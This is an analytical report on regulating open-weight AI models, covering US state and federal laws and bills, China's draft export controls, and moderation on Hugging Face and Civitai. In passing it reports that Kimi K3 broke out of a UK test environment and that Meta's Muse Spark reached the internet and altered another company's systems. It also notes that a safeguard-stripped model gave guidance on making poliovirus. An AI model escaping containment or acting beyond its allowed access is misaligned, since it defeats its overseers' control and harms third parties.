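New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. Under the Act, developers must report an incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

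Neither law exempts open-weight models or sets stricter rules for them. Calder Labs would have no duties under either, because even the large Calder-1 used only about a third of the computation needed for either law to apply. A developer above both thresholds could publish a dangerous model's weights without breaking either law, as long as it followed its own framework and described the risks honestly.

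Some provisions fit open weights poorly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, a duty that ends at publication. Incident reporting depends on the developer hearing of incidents, and it may not hear of those involving copies on other people's machines. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does suit open releases. It disregards help that people could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a release by pointing to an earlier open-weight model that gives the same dangerous advice.

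### A federal review without open-weight models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a review of advanced models before release. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, and the order bars using the process as a mandatory licence, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

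People who attended White House briefings told reporters that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials told companies that the framework might include open-weight models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

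The exclusion spares open-weight developers a possible delay, and it leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) points out. Even companies that wanted a review were unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model. Avoiding the delay is a larger advantage if participation isn't really optional for closed developers, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues.

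A separate White House accord, signed on 29 September, commits leading companies to internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, which have all published model weights. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These controls could reveal a problem in an open-weight model before release, but the published commitments do not specify which findings would stop a release.

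### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would largely turn the state approach into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay a government-licensed organisation to check their compliance and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws aimed at AI development for three years, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) examines that clause closely because SB 53 and RAISE are among the laws at risk. The summary contains no separate rule for open weights.

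Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft, unlike the state laws, defines a critical safety incident without requiring anyone to have suffered harm, a difference that matters for early warning.

In July, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal requiring a new finding, and violations could cost 10 million dollars a day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

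This is the bills' strongest power to stop an open-weight release, though the summary does not mention open weights. An order issued before publication could keep Calder-1 off the internet if the model were large enough to qualify. The order's time limit suits a closed model, which the government can restrict again later. But if an open-weight model is released after the order lapses, any further order would be largely useless.

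The bill went to House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

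### What could a shutdown order reach?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes this as a duty on developers, but the bill's text is narrower. It covers a company only if it operates the technology, offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The technology must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

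After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would also have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable".

If Calder Labs met these thresholds and received an order, it could switch off its own API within minutes, remove its official upload and warn its known licensees. An independent API provider selling access to Calder-1 would have its own duty only if it earned 500 million dollars from the model. Few would earn that much, because several providers usually compete to sell the same open-weight model. People running the model at home could keep using it.

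Calder Labs could not solve this by building a remote switch into Calder-1. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot connect to a network. A switch would have to be part of the program that loads them, and users can load the weights with a different one.

California faced the same problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required a "full shutdown" capability, but amendments limited this to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers could have met that requirement, but it would not have covered any downloaded copy.

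A shutdown duty can still be useful if it applies to everyone who runs the model as a service, each for their own copy. Orders to the main API and cloud providers could end much of the use of the large Calder-1 model within a day. The Kill Switch Act could accommodate such a duty because it requires the government to update its definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available. Lowering the revenue threshold for providers would do more than extending the duty to developers who have no running copies left to shut down.

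| Measure | Developers or companies covered | Treatment of open weights | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models exempt from documentation | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; Commission enforcing since 2 August |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No exemption | The same | In force; Commission has requested information |
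| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as closed | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Same as closed | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal voluntary review | Developers of leading closed models | Excluded | None | Operating; text unpublished |
| Great American AI Act | Most duties above $500 million revenue | No separate rule in the summary | $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
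| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | No separate rule in the summary | $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | Trahan rewriting it; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators earning $500 million from the model | Does not reach copies that others run | $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Introduced in July; not law |

### The dispute over mandatory testing

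Washington's exclusion of open-weight models followed a public campaign. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and companies responded with the letter that Anthropic declined to sign. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models have dangers of their own, because outsiders may not notice when the models fail and a few providers become single points of failure. It asks policymakers to fund computing and shared evaluation tools, avoid "premature restrictions", and tie protections to demonstrated harms.

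Dario Amodei also opposed a ban in his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be the criminals. But he wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

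Amodei and the letter's signatories agree on more than their dispute suggested. The letter praises rigorous evaluation, and Amodei accepts that testing should determine whether open weights add risk. They disagree about who must prove what before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if a company can withdraw its product, but much less reasonable for open weights, which can't be recalled once released. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop.

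Amodei has a commercial interest, as do the signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models. Many signatories build, host or sell services on open models. Amodei's proposal would also burden Anthropic's own releases, though a test that open models fail more often would still help Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them.

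MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agreed with the campaign that open-weight models should not be banned, but not that they should be exempt from review. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, used Meta as an example. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the framework as reported, publishing them would exempt version 1.2 from review, even though Meta would be less able to correct it after release.

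### Does a test say anything about modified copies?

Opponents of mandatory testing object that criminals won't use the version of a model that the government tested. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The original model might have refused the same question and passed the test.

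MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that developers should install safeguards even if someone may remove them. The first point shows why closed models need scrutiny too, but it understates the difference between open and closed models, because the developer of a closed model can still cut off a customer who strips its safeguards.

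A better approach is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers already often give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation models with reduced or no safeguards, and the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*.

Even then, a regulator learns more from a failure than from a pass. If Calder-1 can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, its copies will be able to do so too. If it can't, someone may still modify it later until it can. A regulator can retest a closed model next year and restrict it if the result has changed, but for open weights the first pass has to remain valid for as long as people keep copies. The limit should therefore be stricter than for a closed model of the same ability, although nobody has good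 evidence on how much stricter.

### Making more of the time before release

A regulator's one good opportunity to stop an open-weight model is before its weights are released. After that, it can mostly just punish the developer. Fines may deter a company that has assets to lose and plans further releases, but they are less likely to deter a start-up close to bankruptcy, and they don't undo the release. A 30-day review is short if testers must fine-tune the model themselves and the developer needs time to fix the problems they find.

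Releasing access in stages gives the regulator several opportunities to act. The EU's Code already lists staged access as an option, and a law could make it compulsory for models above a capability threshold. Calder Labs would then publish the weights of the large Calder-1 only after an independent evaluator had reviewed the results of the API and fine-tuning stages. Less capable models could be exempt, as Amodei proposes for testing requirements. Users who need to run a model on their own machines, such as hospitals, would have to wait longer, and competitors with closed models would get a head start.

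To increase open releases, *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes protecting the leading developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the suitable range is narrow, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A developer that declined the protection would have no duty to test anything, so the plan could complement a mandatory test but not replace it.

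### Enforcing a failed test

MacCarthy argues that a test must be backed by a ban on models that fail, and that the government could enforce the ban through intermediaries. People who wanted a prohibited model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He expects a banned model to move to the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users would not use. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

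Both are partly right, depending on the model's size and the ban's timing. A ban on the large Calder-1 could work fairly well even after release, because few people own the hardware to run it. A ban on the small version would have to come before the first upload, because users could share it directly and run it without Hugging Face or a cloud provider.

Foreign developers are harder to reach before release. MacCarthy considers them a bigger enforcement problem than open weights themselves. If Moonshot published a model from Beijing without submitting it for testing, a US regulator would learn of it when everyone else did. EU rules formally cover such a company too, but an open-source developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need a representative in Europe whom the Commission could contact. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would also be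 difficult.

Amodei says that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China shares the interest in preventing them. MacCarthy also favours talks with China. He would strengthen the US position by making compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed. This threat is weaker against a developer that gives its weights away than against one that sells a service. Still, given the terms of K3's licence, Moonshot would lose potential American customers if American companies could no longer offer its models.

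## Do export controls and bans on foreign models produce safeguards?

The Chinese government can make Moonshot submit a model for testing before publishing it from Beijing, but a US regulator cannot. Export law gives the Chinese government one way to do this. A government that treats uploading weights to a public website as an export can require the developer to get permission first. While the developer still controls the only copies, the government can refuse, ask for changes or just keep a record.

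Whether export controls and bans produce safeguards depends on what the developer must show to get permission. If permission depends only on a model's size or on who receives it, the rule gives the developer no reason to make the model safer.

### What China's draft covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), lists 23 of them under AI and sets a 15 November deadline for comments. Of the AI technologies, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

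The most important entry for open-weight models covers the "core technology" of large models, including weights, key training checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. An exporter would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has "global leading" ability, which means it ranks in the world's top ten.

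Reports differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the controls as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking condition. JT&N, which works through the draft entry by entry, treats important data as a separate ground for control. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also says any one of the three thresholds is enough. On this reading, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence even if it was trained on no important data.

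More models exceed the parameter threshold than the computation threshold. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found no released Chinese model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations as of 20 October. The highest total was about 2 × 10²⁵. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of the network for each token, so a model can be very large without needing a correspondingly large amount of computation.

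The ranking condition is the least predictable. The draft does not specify who would rank the models, and a model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, training efficiency or safety. Read literally, the condition could make a model harder to export because it ranked in the top ten for safety. If Calder Labs were Chinese, even Calder-1, with 300 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall well below both numerical thresholds. It would need a licence only if it met the ranking condition or fell under another entry.

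Two further entries, on training data, would forbid exporting a model trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and require a licence to export one trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. JT&N describes two exceptions. The first applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, adds no substantial research ability in the field's core technology, does not reappear in the model's answers and is properly secured. The second applies if anyone can lawfully obtain the data. These entries protect Chinese secrets but do not help victims of a model's misuse.

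The entries on hacking come closer to a safeguard. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. A developer could respond by making a model worse at attacks. But for large models in general, the published conditions do not include refusals, data filtering or a test of what someone could fine-tune the model to do. A carefully filtered model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, while an obscure one with 1.9 trillion and no safeguards might not.

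### Easier treatment for open source and API access

The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Its spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that developers who open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, granted more or less on filing (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. How a model in the restricted category is treated would depend on how its developer offers it abroad.

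| How the developer offers a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Who could apply service-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls | The developer |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence | The developer |
| By giving the weights to one foreign customer | Export; normally needs a licence | The customer |
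| By publishing the weights | Export, with an automatic licence | Whoever runs a copy |
| As a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls | The maker of the app or device, if anyone |

This order has little to do with the risk of misuse. A developer would face a fuller review for giving weights to one identified foreign bank than for publishing them for everyone, including that bank, to download. The lightweight exclusion also covers the models that people can most easily run at home, although JT&N warns that the ministry has not defined the exclusion in detail and that calling a product "on-device" may not be enough to qualify.

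The exclusion of APIs follows from the ministry's basic test, which is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer who sends requests to a server in China receives answers but no weights. The exclusion applies whether or not the developer filters those requests.

Much depends on how closely officials review filings for automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who finds it unclear what the fast route means and expects that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. If officials approve every filing, the licence adds little more than a record, but they could turn it into a safety check, without changing the text, by asking about hacking ability. Automatic licences presumably would not help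 with the banned entries, since the catalogue offers licences only for restricted technology.

### Registration, and what followed the consultation

The announcement immediately requires exporters to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue applies, and it covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, passes control of the technology's owner to a foreign entity, or receives a specific instruction from the ministry. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

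ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and interprets the duty as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license. The announcement's list of the main details a company must give covers the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, but not safety tests. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

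The rule on foreign control makes it harder for a developer to avoid export controls by moving abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had relocated to Singapore, and Chinese authorities forced the parties to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that a similar sale would now require an export licence.

Registration did not stop open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed registering some recent and forthcoming models. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Akin's analysis, published five days later, still treats the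 catalogue as a proposal and the scope of registration as unsettled.

The draft excludes technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out models above the thresholds before the final version is issued. That would leave less time for the testing that an export rule might otherwise encourage.

### Did the draft make Chinese developers more cautious?

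In November, several leading Chinese developers released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut such functions from Hy4 before releasing it early that month, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the newest version of Qwen without publishing the full model's weights. Ding and Anderson present these decisions as following the proposed export ban.

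The draft probably had some influence on the hacking changes. Its ban on malicious-code technology gives developers a reason to stay well within the limit, particularly if exceeding it would rule out the automatic licence. Companies also knew the revision was coming and could have started adapting months before October. The Business Times reports that it had been in preparation since the first half of the year, with input from industry. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, discusses an earlier Reuters report that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to consider limits on their most advanced models.

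That early contact also makes the draft's own effect harder to isolate. Hy4 came out at most a month after the draft. Tencent could have trained new refusals in that time, but it is unlikely to have had time to filter its training data and train a large model again. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the draft.

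The developers had other reasons to be careful. Ding and Anderson mention a CrowdStrike finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and a test in which Kimi K3 broke out of an environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. American companies were already restricting their most capable hacking models, and Chinese developers faced possible US sanctions. None of the developers told Bloomberg that the draft was the reason for their caution.

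The case is weakest for Alibaba. Webster notes that Alibaba had already kept its top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons, while DeepSeek and others continued to publish theirs. A company that sells cloud services can earn more from a model that its rivals cannot host. The draft slightly favours APIs because they need no licence, but DeepSeek and MiniMax still released models openly under the same interim rules.

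It is also unclear how much safer the changed models are. Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after the changes. If Tencent and Moonshot mainly relied on trained refusals, the change will not last in any version with downloadable weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk.

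### The American exemption for published weights

The United States briefly had a general export control on model weights, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to much of the world. A leaked draft of the rule, described in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, said that models of this size would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would support foreign militaries.

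The final rule exempted published weights. An American company might have needed a licence to send a model to one customer in India, but could have posted the same file publicly without one. The exemption makes sense if the rule is meant to protect America's technical lead over rivals, because a published model is no longer secret. It makes much less sense if the rule is meant to keep models from helping people make weapons, since a non-expert can use a public file more easily than a stolen one.

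The Biden administration judged that the benefits of open publication still outweighed the risks, following the approach of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew.

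Monitoring avoids blocking harmless models without evidence, but evidence from a released model can only change how the next one is treated. It also requires someone to monitor models before release, and the federal review set up in 2026 excludes open-weight models.

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before it could have much effect. ChinaTalk dates its rescission to May 2025, and ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that a chip rule of November 2026 revoked it. (That newer rule mainly concerns chips and remote access to them.)

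In June 2026 the government tried a different approach with its order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel the Commerce Department's decisions to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat giving someone access to it as an export. China's draft takes the opposite position on access. Commerce had withdrawn the order by early July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

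### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, known as "prior restraints", and rarely allow them under the First Amendment. Opponents of controls on open weights argue that uploading a model is publishing, so a licence requirement is a prior restraint.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was expressive and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

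These cases apply imperfectly to weights. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. The objection still has some force, because researchers study and exchange weights as part of their work. Even if weights count as speech, the government may have more room to regulate what they do than what they express. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

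On that reasoning, a narrow rule against publishing a model that has been shown to help novices make a pathogen is more likely to survive in court than a licensing requirement for every model above a certain size. A parameter threshold like China's would be hard to defend in the United States. The objection is also relevant to compulsory testing, so a legislature would be wise to set short deadlines, clear criteria and a quick route to a judge.

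### Would banning Chinese models stop misuse?

The US government cannot decide which models Moonshot publishes, but it can restrict what Americans do with them. Its usual tools are poorly suited to free downloads. Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to that developer, such as chips and software, but does not forbid anyone to use its models. Financial sanctions would go further and could stop an American company from paying Moonshot for API access or signing the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of larger sellers. However, a hobbyist can download the model without paying anyone or signing an agreement.

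Sanctions would also raise a speech problem. The main US sanctions statute bars the president from using it to block imports of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on this limit when they halted an attempted ban on TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights count as informational materials is debatable. A government purchasing rule avoids most of this problem because the government is choosing its own suppliers.

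The Republican chairs of two House committees took roughly that approach in a report of 20 November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* says they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

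These recommendations could reduce some risks. A power company may reasonably worry that a foreign model has hidden flaws or that Beijing could cut off the supplier, and China's draft makes the second worry more concrete. But the recommendations are unlikely to reduce misuse much. A contractor that gives up Qwen was probably not using it for attacks, and the hackers in CrowdStrike's 14 countries are not federal contractors. Amodei made the same point when he opposed a ban on American businesses using these models.

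If Calder-1 were Chinese and Pellworth sold its drafting software to a federal agency, the ban would force Pellworth to rebuild the product on another model and test it again, but it would not affect the home user with an altered copy. Extending the ban to American hosting platforms and cloud companies, as MacCarthy proposes for models that fail a test, would affect criminals more, but providers outside the United States could still offer the large version.

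A ban based on nationality also wastes the leverage of access to the American market. Moonshot would gain nothing by filtering its training data or submitting K3's successor to outside testers, because the model would still be banned as Chinese. MacCarthy's alternative, admitting any model that complies with safety rules, would give Moonshot a reason to do that work before publishing. It would also cover models from California, which a nationality ban does not affect.

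## Can hosting platforms keep harmful models out of circulation?

A rule for hosting platforms avoids much of the difficulty of reaching foreign developers, because Hugging Face can delete a file uploaded from Beijing as easily as one from California. It also covers people who modify existing models, whom laws aimed at developers mostly miss. Many of the most openly harmful models come from individuals who adapted someone else's model for one purpose, such as making pictures of a particular actress.

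Nearly all the research on hosting platforms concerns image models. The typical file is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on trained on a few pictures to teach a base model, such as Stable Diffusion, one face, character or style. Users load the LoRA together with the base model, which provides the general ability to make images.

### What a host can do

Before a model goes public, a host can scan the file, read its name and description, look at the sample images and, at greater cost, run the model to see what it produces. It can also check the file against models it has already removed, usually by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a host can recognise an exact copy but not an altered one.

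Civitai gives every model on its site a hash. Since October 2026 it has also refused to publish a file that is already live on another creator's page, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). This check protects creators' work from being copied, but paired with a list of banned files, it could also block re-uploads of those files. That same month, Civitai stopped checking the captions on training pictures when people train a model on the site, and now checks only the word that triggers the model.

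A host can also require uploaders to document details such as the base model, the training data and the intended use. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) proposes requiring uploaders to state whether the people a model depicts have consented, and to provide evidence. Uploaders can lie, but the host can remove a model for a missing or false statement without having to prove how anyone used it.

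Hosts can verify uploaders, for example through a payment card or an identity document. This makes it harder for a banned person to return under a new name, but it also burdens hobbyists who share harmless work. Hosts can also gate downloads by making users log in, confirm their age or accept terms, which deters some casual users and leaves a record of who downloaded the file.

Once a model is public, the host can respond to reports, hide the model from search, stop its maker from earning money on the site, delete the file or close the account. Hugging Face seems to have deleted files more readily than it has closed accounts. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most uploaders it had identified in an earlier investigation still appeared to have their accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

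Deciding which language models to prohibit is often harder than finding them. Someone who uploads a copy of Calder-1 with its refusals removed will probably say so in the title. Hugging Face could find most such copies with a simple search, yet it lists thousands of them. Both security researchers and criminals use these models, and no single victim can complain about one. A model built to imitate a named woman has an identifiable victim, which is probably why both policy and law restrict such models more.

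### What Hugging Face and Civitai prohibit

Hawkins and colleagues compared the two sites' policies from around the end of 2024. They quote Hugging Face's policy, which applied to models as well as images, as prohibiting "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". On that wording, almost every model of a real person broke the rules, because none of the model cards they examined mentioned consent.

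404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later read the policy more narrowly and found nothing that explicitly forbade such models. It quotes one ban on unlawful, defamatory or deceptive content and another on sexual content used for harassment or made without consent. Either Hugging Face changed the text or the two readings differ about what it covers. Under the first reading, a moderator can delete a likeness model on sight, but under the second, the moderator must decide whether it is sexual, unlawful or deceptive. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reviewed the policies of seven model-sharing sites, including the two discussed here, and concluded that all seven prohibit or restrict models of real people.

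Civitai's old policy prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context", but, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, it focused on what visitors could see on the site. An uploader could advertise a model with ordinary portraits and mention its sexual purpose only in the tags or description. Civitai closed this gap on 22 May 2025 by banning all models and images of real people, even non-sexual ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) gives fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face as an example of banned content.

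The sites also enforce their rules differently. Hugging Face relies heavily on users' reports, according to Wang and colleagues. Civitai screens more actively, at least for child abuse material, and has signed commitments drawn up by the child-safety organisation Thorn. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Civitai update saying that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and was removing five to ten models a month. These figures come from Civitai itself, and Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* also drew on a survey that the companies filled in. Still, Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, though they found tens of thousands of models of celebrities.

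In October 2026 Civitai also opened an appeals form, and it now gives makers a link to appeal when it removes their models. Appeals matter more as screening becomes more automatic, because a filter that looks for a celebrity's name will also catch other people with the same name.

### Payment companies and the UK

Payment companies pushed Civitai to restrict content faster than any regulator had. In spring 2025 the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor in May and announced that it would pause card payments from May 23, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

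Civitai introduced the full ban on real people the day before the pause. It told users that it had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law clearly required a host to remove every likeness model, so the payment deadline better explains the ban's timing and breadth.

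This pressure works only on a host that needs to take card payments, and it involves no public process. No court or legislature decided that a satirical model of Vladimir Putin should be removed along with the sexual ones. The rule also had to satisfy a payment company worried about its reputation, and this favours a broad, easily explained ban over a narrow one that needs judgement.

Civitai chose to block all visitors from the UK from the end of 24 July 2025. In a notice copied in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it attributed the decision to the Online Safety Act. It said a team of its size could not manage the Act's age checks, legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Civitai said it hoped to return but gave no date.

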